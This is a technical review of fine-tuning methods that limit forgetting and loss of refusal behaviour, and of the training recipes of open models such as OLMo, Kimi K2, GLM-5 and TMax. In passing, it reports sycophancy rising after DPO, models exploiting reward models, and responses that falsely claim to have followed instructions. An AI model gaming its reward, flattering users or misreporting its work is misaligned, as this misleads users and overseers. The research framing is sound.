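Their explanation is that an update does not change ordinary behavior if it responds only to input directions that ordinary prompts do not use. They compared the main input directions of each update with those of the original matrix, and the highest similarity was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full training.

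This seems to conflict with the work on intruder dimensions, which found that new components unlike the original ones caused forgetting. Low similarity is also weak evidence of separation, because two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.016. The comparison also covered only the eight strongest directions of each matrix, so an update could be unlike all eight and still respond to ordinary prompts through the thousands of others.

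Measurements of the model's internal activations are more convincing. After refusal training, LoRA shifted them less than full training did on harmless prompts and more on jailbreaks. The explanation depends on this selectivity, which a developer can check directly. This selectivity may be easier to achieve for refusals than for other behavior, because a refusal depends on recognizing a certain kind of request. Adapters trained on finance and code overlapped more with the original directions and caused more loss.

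### From L2 penalties to elastic weight consolidation

A weight penalty leaves every weight free to change, but charges for the distance. The simplest version, an L2 penalty, adds

λ Σ (θᵢ − θ₀,ᵢ)²

to the training loss, where θ₀,ᵢ is the starting value of weight i and λ is the strength. This treats all weights alike, although some matter far more to old abilities than others.

Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, gives each weight its own importance:

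λ Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ₀,ᵢ)².

The idea comes from approximating the loss on old tasks near θ₀. Earlier training has roughly minimized that loss, so its slope there is close to zero, and the increase from a small change depends mainly on curvature. A weight with high curvature is one where a small change does a lot of damage. The method estimates the curvature with the Fisher information,

Fᵢ = E[(∂ ln π(y | x) / ∂θᵢ)²],

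which is the average squared effect of the weight on the log-probability of responses to old prompts.

Suppose the loss on old tasks rises by 100a² + b² when two weights change by a and b, and learning the new task requires a + b = 1. An L2 penalty is smallest when both weights change by 0.5, which raises the old loss by 25.25. A penalty weighted by importance is smallest when the first changes by about 0.01 and the second by about 0.99, which raises the old loss by only 0.99.

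The Fisher penalty is closely related to the KL penalties described earlier. For small changes, and ignoring interactions between weights,

KL(π₀‖π) ≈ ½ Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ₀,ᵢ)²,

where π₀ is the starting model and the KL divergence is measured on the prompts used to estimate F. Elastic weight consolidation therefore approximates a KL penalty on old prompts without having to run the model on them throughout training. In exchange, it becomes less accurate as the weights move away from θ₀, and it misses damage that comes from changing several weights together.

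Weight penalties have had little testing in preference training. Lin and colleagues' comparison included L1 and L2 penalties, but not one weighted by importance.

### Applying the idea to LoRA

Storing an importance value for every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by estimating importance only for the LoRA weights. Its method, LaLoRA, computes gradients on a few batches of text that represents old abilities, then uses their squares to scale the penalty for changing each LoRA weight.

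LoRA initializes B to zero, so changing A alone has no effect on the output, and A's gradients are zero. In the basic version of LaLoRA, the penalty at this starting point therefore restrains only B.

The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K with rank-16 adapters. "Old abilities" is the average score on the three benchmarks that Biderman and colleagues used, and the figures are averages over three runs.

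| Method | Old abilities | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 60.9% | 24.8% |
| L2 penalty, mild | 63.3% | 24.8% |
| L2 penalty, strong | 65.7% | 18.4% |
| LaLoRA, mild | 63.5% | 25.3% |
| LaLoRA, strong | 64.9% | 24.0% |

(The paper's text gives 65.9% for the strong version of LaLoRA, but its table gives 64.9% and a gain of 4.0 points, which fits the baseline of 60.9%.)

Weighting the penalty by importance made almost no difference when the penalty was mild, but it helped when the researchers tried to preserve more old ability. The strong L2 penalty kept slightly more old ability than LaLoRA but lowered GSM8K accuracy by over 6 points, compared with less than 1 for LaLoRA. The exact gap is uncertain because GSM8K scores varied by 2 to 4 points between runs for some of these settings. However, the researchers report that LaLoRA had a better trade-off across a range of strengths and with a second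 model and dataset.

LaLoRA needs very little data to estimate which weights are important. One batch from each of the three benchmarks worked nearly as well as two, and including interactions between weights in the estimates did not help. However, the researchers measured forgetting on the same three benchmarks. When they estimated importance from only one, either WinoGrande or ARC, forgetting also fell on the other two, so the protection extends at least to similar tasks. It might not extend to translation or coding.

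The target task was supervised mathematics training. A developer could apply the same penalty during DPO or PPO, and could estimate importance on refusals as well as on knowledge, but would need to test those uses separately.

### Restricting updates that disturb safety

Ordinary LoRA does not reliably preserve alignment when the new task is unrelated to safety. *AlignGuard-LoRA* (Das, Borah and colleagues, 2025) trained a safety-aligned Llama 3 model on standard language tasks and found that LoRA and full fine-tuning both made it refuse fewer harmful requests. Two methods try to prevent this by singling out the part of an update that affects safety.

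Safe LoRA is applied after training. It uses the difference in weights between an aligned model and its unaligned version to represent safety, and projects a layer's LoRA update onto that difference if the two are too dissimilar. This needs no safety data, but it assumes that the difference mostly represents safety, and alignment training usually teaches other things as well. Safe LoRA did poorly in Azarbal and colleagues' experiment on emergent misalignment, though that is a different problem from a model no longer refusing harmful requests.

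AlignGuard-LoRA acts during training. It has three main steps:

1. It computes the Fisher information, including interactions between weights, and finds the directions in which the loss is most sensitive.
2. It splits the LoRA update into a part along those directions, which it treats as critical to alignment, and a remainder, which it treats as belonging to the task.
3. It penalizes the first part according to its sensitivity, applies a separate penalty to the remainder, and adds a term that discourages the two from overlapping.

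If one direction has a sensitivity of 9 and another has a sensitivity of 1, a step of 0.1 adds a penalty of 0.09 along the first and 0.01 along the second. Training can therefore change the weights more freely along the second.

Das and colleagues built DriftCheck, a set of 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless one-line prompts, to measure the effect. They report that AlignGuard-LoRA reduced the loss of alignment by 50% in the best case compared with ordinary fine-tuning, with task performance close to that of full training.

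This result warrants caution, partly because the Fisher information comes from the loss on the new task. The sensitive directions are therefore the ones that matter most to that task, and nothing in the calculation makes them specific to safety. The researchers support their choice by showing that updates along these directions reduce refusals on DriftCheck, but they also use DriftCheck to evaluate the method. A LaLoRA-style estimate from examples of refusals would identify safety-relevant weights more directly.

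The harmless half of DriftCheck consists of ordinary requests, such as asking who discovered penicillin, so a model could pass even if it had begun to refuse innocent requests that sound dangerous. The imitation replay described earlier caused this problem in Mistral, so a test of retained refusals should also include innocent requests that sound dangerous.

Das and colleagues also claim that the method reduces forgetting of pretraining text by up to half. Part of their evidence is that the error of a fitted curve fell from 0.48 to 0.31 on scientific papers. That error measures how well the curve predicts the loss, so it can be small even when the model has forgotten a great deal. They acknowledge that the method is sensitive to its settings, which include two penalty strengths and the number of protected directions, and that computing the Fisher information takes a lot of computation for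 large models.

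## How released models combine these methods, and what each costs

Most of the experiments so far tested one protective method at a time on a fairly small model. Developers of released models combine several methods across several training stages, and their reports seldom include comparisons showing how much each method contributes. Several recent recipes have dropped the KL penalty towards a fixed reference model and rely more on rewards that a program can check, limits on each update, and a final stage that restores lost skills.

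### What recent reports confirm

The models in this table have open weights and at least partly public recipes. OLMo and TMax come from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), Kimi from Moonshot AI, and GLM-5 from Z.ai. The sampling policy is the version of the model that generated the training responses. It can be slightly older than the version being updated. A dash marks an unconfirmed choice.

| Model | Date | KL penalty towards a fixed reference | Limit on distance from the sampling policy | Protection through data |
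|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 32B | March 2025 | β = 0.1 | Clipping | – |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | None | Penalty on changes in log-probability | Extra loss on hand-selected examples |
| Olmo 3 7B | December 2025 | Reference term in DPO | Clipping | – |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | None in reasoning training | Clipping and masking | Distillation from earlier checkpoints |
| TMax 9B | June 2026 | None | Masking | – |
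| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | None, according to Lambert | Masking, according to Lambert | Distillation from nine specialized models |

Neither of the two most detailed recipes, Kimi K2's and GLM-5's, includes low-rank updates. Kimi K2's training system sends all the weights to the sampling engine after each update, and GLM-5's training froze only one component of the attention layers by default. Neither recipe lists weight averaging among its post-training safeguards.

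OLMo 2 is an example of the earlier practice. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes training the 32-billion-parameter model with GRPO, using 16 responses per prompt and a KL penalty coefficient (β) of 0.1. This stage used reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer.

The reference model in such a recipe can change between stages. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), which retrained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 with Ai2's code, ran two RLVR stages and measured KL from a frozen copy of the model that started each stage, so the second stage's penalty did not pull the model back towards where it was before the first. The code used the K3 estimate of KL. Lambert says in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* that Ai2's current code differentiates this estimate as part of the loss. If the code used for the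 retraining did the same, the penalty's average gradient was that of forward KL at each token, and it restrained the model differently from InstructGPT's penalty.

### Olmo 3: better benchmarks and more sycophancy

Olmo 3 and its predecessor Tülu 3 go through instruction training, then DPO, then RLVR. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives unusually clear evidence for including DPO. Continuing supervised training on the chosen responses from the same preference data lowered scores on every evaluation, while DPO raised them. A 7-billion-parameter model also did better after 1,000 steps of RLVR if it had gone through DPO first, although the model without DPO nearly caught up on some hard tests, such as the AIME mathematics competition.

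In this case preference training improved existing abilities, so there was no alignment tax on average. Much of the data came from "delta learning", which pairs a response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter version. The contrast between the two responses probably mattered more than the quality of the better one. Imitating the larger model's response can harm a model that already writes good responses, but learning from the difference between the two may still improve it.

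According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), Olmo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through RLVR. DPO's reference term did not prevent the increase. Training on only the GPT-judged pairs led to less sycophancy than training on only the delta-learning pairs.

The strength of that reference term depends on the form of the loss as well as on β. *WildTrace* (2026), which retrained Olmo 3 models on the published data, set β to 5, compared with 0.01 to 0.5 in earlier sections. In standard DPO, a β of 5 would cut a pair's weight from 0.5 to 0.007 once its margin reached 1. If the loss averages log-probabilities over tokens, a β of 5 on 300-token responses has the same effect as 5/300, or about 0.017, in standard DPO. Developers who copy a β should check which form of the loss it came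 from.

### Kimi K2: a moving anchor and selected examples

Lambert describes Kimi's recipes from K2 to K3 as having no KL penalty and no reference policy. For K2, this is true only of a fixed reference. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) gives the loss for each sampled response as

(r − r̄ − τ ln(π(y) / π_old(y)))²,

where r is the response's reward, r̄ is the average reward for responses to the same prompt, π_old is the previous policy that wrote them, and τ is the strength of the restraint. The loss is zero when

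π(y) = π_old(y) exp((r − r̄)/τ).

Apart from a scaling constant, this is the optimum for the earlier KL penalty, with τ replacing β and the previous policy replacing the reference model.

Like the moving-average references described earlier, this anchor limits each step more than the total distance the policy moves over many updates. If each round reached its optimum, n rounds would multiply the original probabilities by exp(nr/τ), again up to a constant, the same result as a fixed reference with β = τ/n. In the earlier three-response example, ten rounds at τ = 1 would give the same policy as β = 0.1.

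Moonshot AI trained K2 with an auxiliary loss like InstructGPT's, called PTX, to prevent forgetting and to avoid overfitting the limited set of tasks in reinforcement learning. It computed the loss on hand-selected, high-quality examples instead of a random sample of pretraining text. Moonshot AI reports that this substantially improved generalization across domains, but gives no scores comparing training with and without the loss. It also omits the number of examples and the weight on the loss, so other developers cannot reproduce the method or judge its drawbacks.

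### GLM-5: restoring skills at the end

GLM-5's reinforcement learning has separate stages for reasoning, for tasks that use tools, and for general conversation. *GLM-5* (2026) reports removing the KL term from the reasoning stage "to accelerate RL improvement". The report does not compare this with training that keeps the term, and it describes the removal only for that stage.

The developers acknowledge that training on one objective after another can degrade skills from earlier stages. Their remedy is a final stage of on-policy distillation. The finished checkpoints from earlier stages act as teachers, and the prompts come from the data that each teacher trained on. GLM-5 writes a response, and each token receives the score

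ln(π_teacher / π).

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the current model gives it 0.2, the score is ln 3, or 1.10, and the update makes the token more probable. If the probabilities are reversed, the score is −1.10.

Averaged over the model's own responses, this score is −KL(π‖π_teacher). The last stage therefore minimizes reverse KL, as the standard penalty does, but with no competing reward. Its choice of prompts and teachers should help retention more than the standard penalty does. The prompts exercise the skills at risk, and earlier experiments suggest that measuring KL on such prompts is more effective than measuring it on the new task. Each teacher has already learned the skill, whereas a reference model from before reinforcement learning would pull the student back towards its weaker earlier performance.

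The GLM-5 report describes this stage as recovering skills quickly, but its account of the method gives no before-and-after scores. Because the student copies the teacher token by token, it could also copy the teacher's faults, as happened with self-distillation in Wang and colleagues' experiments. GLM-5's teachers are finished checkpoints, so the student's errors cannot pass back to them.

Kimi K3 seems to follow a similar plan on a larger scale. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active for each token. According to study notes on the report by Diogenes / Oratis, also titled *Kimi K3*, post-training started with supervised training, followed by nine reinforcement learning "experts" covering different domains and levels of reasoning effort, which were then distilled into one model. Training experts separately keeps one stage from overwriting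 another, but the final distillation can still lose some of what each expert learned.

### Why the fixed KL penalty declined

Lambert attributes the penalty's smaller role mainly to checkable rewards, which leave a model fewer errors to exploit than a learned reward model does. Lambert also says developers of reasoning models often dropped the penalty to help the model learn. The penalty also uses memory, which matters more as models grow.

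Lambert shows one run in which a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model trained for about a million episodes with β = 0. The reward climbed, while the KL from the original model rose and then fluctuated without growing uncontrollably. This result is encouraging for stability, but one run with a checkable reward is little evidence about forgetting.

The argument is weaker for rewards learned from preferences. The GLM-5 report warns that reward models which give each response a single score are easier to exploit than rule-based rewards. For general conversation, GLM-5 therefore combines three kinds of reward: rules, single-score reward models, and language models that write out an evaluation. The last kind is harder to exploit but gives noisier scores. The developers also train on responses written by human experts, because optimizing only on model output tended to produce verbose and formulaic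 writing.

Kimi K2 shows that a developer can use subjective rewards without a fixed reference model. For tasks such as creative writing, the model compares its own responses in pairs against written rubrics, some designed specifically to prevent exploitation of the reward. Training continually updates the version of the model that acts as critic, using results from checkable tasks, and a token limit penalizes overlong responses. These measures are meant to improve the reward, whereas a KL penalty would limit how far the model can move in pursuit of a bad one. No public ablation shows whether they fully replace a KL penalty.

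Even checkable rewards can be wrong. K2's training includes a separate check for responses that falsely claim to have followed an instruction. In GLM-5's reasoning stage, judge models supply some of the right-or-wrong rewards, and they can make mistakes.

*GUI-Libra* (2026) reports a case where dropping the KL penalty hurt training. It trains agents to operate graphical interfaces, using a program that can recognize the recorded correct action but may not recognize others that would work equally well. Without the penalty, the variety of the agent's actions fell sharply, which the researchers interpreted as premature collapse and overfitting. A small penalty stabilized training and made tests on recorded steps a better predictor of success on live tasks. Developers whose rewards are only partly reliable therefore have good reason to test a small β before setting it to zero.

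Even a perfect reward does not protect abilities outside the task, so developers who remove the penalty still need another way to preserve them, such as K2's selected examples or GLM-5's final distillation.

### Drift between the sampling and training engines

Newer recipes still limit drift, but measure it from the policy that generated the responses. Large developers use one software engine to generate text quickly and another to compute gradients. The two can assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights, because they perform the arithmetic differently. Developers also often generate responses while training continues, so the sampling engine may use weights several updates old.

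Small differences between the two engines' log-probabilities add up over a long task. If they differ by about 0.01 per token, in random directions, the total difference over 40,000 tokens is typically 0.01 × √40,000 = 2 nats, so the engines' probabilities for the whole response would differ by a factor of about 7. A penalty towards the reference model does not address this, since the engines' probabilities can differ even before training has changed the model.

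GLM-5 handles differences between its training and sampling engines separately from changes to the model since a response was sampled. For each token, its code divides the training engine's probability by the sampling engine's, using the same old weights in both. If the ratio is below 0.5 or above 2, the token contributes nothing to the update. For example, the code ignores a token with a probability of 0.1 in the training engine and 0.4 in the sampling engine, because the ratio is 0.25. Ordinary clipping then limits changes in token probability since sampling, with thresholds of 0.8 and 1.28 times the old probability.

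The same report shows how serious the mismatch can be. GLM-5's attention selects the 2,048 most relevant earlier entries for each token. Fast selection routines that could give different results on repeated runs made performance collapse within a few steps of reinforcement learning. Switching to a slower routine that always gives the same result solved the problem. The developers also froze the component that ranks the entries.

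### TMax: measuring the trade-off

TMax, a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal, provides the most direct evidence on the KL penalty in this kind of training. In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) used a reward based only on the final outcome, with small adjustments for stability. Their 9-billion-parameter model solved 33% of Terminal-Bench 2.0, more than much larger models from earlier work. Lambert, a co-author, reports that a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the team left it out (β = 0). The model card for Ai2's *tmax 9b* confirms this setting.

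Collapse was mainly a problem in long tasks. According to Lambert, instabilities grew once a task passed ten model turns and did not appear below five. The final recipe handles them with divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO), which masks tokens according to how much their probability has changed. DPPO measures this change by total variation. It treats each token as a choice between that token and everything else, so the total variation is the difference between the token's old and new probabilities. TMax sets the threshold at 0.1.

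| Probability when sampled | Probability now | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 10 | 0.0009 |
| 0.50 | 0.62 | 1.24 | 0.12 |

GLM-5's clipping thresholds apply to the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. They would block a further increase for a rare token whose ratio is already large, and allow one for a common token whose probability has risen by more but whose ratio is smaller. DPPO would do the opposite, because its rule reflects how much the model's behavior has changed, whereas a ratio can become very large for a token that remains very rare.

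Ai2 also relied on checkpoint selection. It trained for 500 steps but released the checkpoint from step 200, which did best on a smaller terminal benchmark. Using an earlier checkpoint limits how far the model moves from its starting point, much as a penalty does. Terminal-Bench measures the skill that TMax training targeted, so its score does not show how training without a penalty affected the model's other abilities.

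### Memory and computation

At two bytes per weight, a frozen reference copy of a 70-billion-parameter model takes 140 GB of memory. Full training with the Adam optimizer commonly needs about 16 bytes per weight, including gradients and optimizer state, or 1,120 GB, so the reference copy adds one-eighth to that. For Kimi K2, with 1.04 trillion parameters, a frozen copy would take about 2.1 TB. The K2 report puts the memory for its weights and accumulated gradients at roughly 6 TB, so a reference copy would add about a third.

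Scoring every response with the reference model also adds computation. A forward pass takes about two operations per weight for each token and a full training pass takes about six, so scoring adds about a third to the computation of a single training pass. It adds a smaller share to the whole run because generating the responses also takes time.

LoRA removes most of the memory overhead because the base weights stay frozen, so the same copy can act as the reference when the adapter is switched off. If the adapter has 1% as many weights as a 70-billion-parameter model, training needs roughly 140 GB for the base and 11 GB for the adapter. The reference pass still takes computation, and sharing the base weights works only if the base is the intended reference. A developer who continues training an existing instruction adapter must also keep a frozen copy of that adapter, which takes another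 1.4 GB.

Because DPO's responses never change, developers can save memory even with full training by computing the reference model's log-probabilities once, storing them, and unloading the model. Ai2's DPO script does this. For 250,000 pairs, the stored values take about 2 MB.

Storing predictions is less attractive for a KL penalty on replayed text because the penalty uses the probability of every possible next token. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and two bytes per value, the predictions for one million tokens of text would take up 256 GB, more than the frozen 70-billion-parameter model.

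The table compares the methods for a model of that size.

| Method | Extra memory during training | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, full training | 140 GB | Reference pass over every sampled response |
| KL penalty, LoRA | Little or none | The same pass with the adapter off |
| DPO with stored reference values | A few megabytes | One reference pass over the data before training |
| Pretraining text or replay | Little | Full training pass on every added example |
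| Masking tokens by engine mismatch | Little | Little, if the sampling engine records its probabilities |
| Final distillation | 140 GB for each teacher loaded at once | New responses, a teacher pass and a training pass |
| Weight averaging | None | Evaluation at every ratio |

Adding more text means more training. Replay that makes up 10% of the training examples increases the number of examples by about 11%, while InstructGPT's much heavier mix doubled training time. Distillation can need relatively few responses because the teacher scores every token. GLM-5's distillation stage needed only one response per prompt, compared with 32 in its reasoning stage. However, keeping many teachers takes a lot of storage. If each of Kimi K3's nine experts is a full copy at two bytes per weight, together they take up about 50 TB.

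### The hidden cost of averaging

In *ACLArena* (2026), the formula for averaging several models that share a starting point is

θ = θ₀ + Σ λₖ (θₖ − θ₀),

where λₖ is the weight on model k. Developers can weight the models equally or search over a grid, and the grid grows quickly. In steps of 0.1, there are nine intermediate mixtures of two models. With weights that sum to 1, three models have 66 possible combinations and five have 1,001.

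Evaluating even a few averaged models can take substantial computation when the tests require long answers. Suppose a test suite has 10,000 questions and the model writes 5,000 tokens for each. Testing nine mixing ratios then requires generating 450 million tokens. Training with DPO on 250,000 pairs of 500-token responses processes 250 million tokens and takes about three times as much computation per token, so the testing takes about 60% as much computation as the training. A developer can save most of the testing computation by screening every ratio on a small test and running the full suite on the best two or three.

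The best ratio also depends on the skill. *Athanor* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents carry out post-training research. One agent moved a merged model further from its base by scaling up the difference between them, where a factor of 1 leaves the merged model unchanged.

| Factor | Logic score | Knowledge score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 56.4 | n/a |
| 1.1 | 59.6 | 66.8 |
| 1.2 | 63.0 | 65.7 |
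| 1.3 | n/a | 63.8 |

Going from 1.1 to 1.2 gained 3.4 points on logic and lost 1.1 on knowledge. Hu and colleagues found no benefit from going past the trained model, so the useful range evidently varies. Averaging two equally strong models from separate lines of training scored about 2.7 points higher than the better one, but averaging a strong model with weaker ones did not improve on the strong model alone. Each of these results is a single observation, and the models had gone through reinforcement learning for reasoning tasks.

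### What developers leave out

OpenAI published β, γ and the composition of each batch for InstructGPT. Developers of closed models usually do not disclose which reference model they used for their current systems, whether they kept a KL penalty, how much data from earlier training they replayed, whether they averaged checkpoints, or what their ablations found.

Outside researchers usually cannot measure a closed model's KL divergence from its starting model, because this requires the probabilities that both models give to the same responses, and developers rarely offer access to the starting model. They can find that a new version is worse at some task than the last one, but they cannot tell whether preference training caused the loss, or whether a protective method prevented a larger one.

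Kimi K2's weights are open, but details of its auxiliary loss are missing. Ai2 releases its training data and code along with its weights, so *WildTrace* and *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* were able to rerun parts of its recipes to detect which text a model had trained on. Someone could use the same approach to repeat a training stage with one protection removed and measure what the model forgets.
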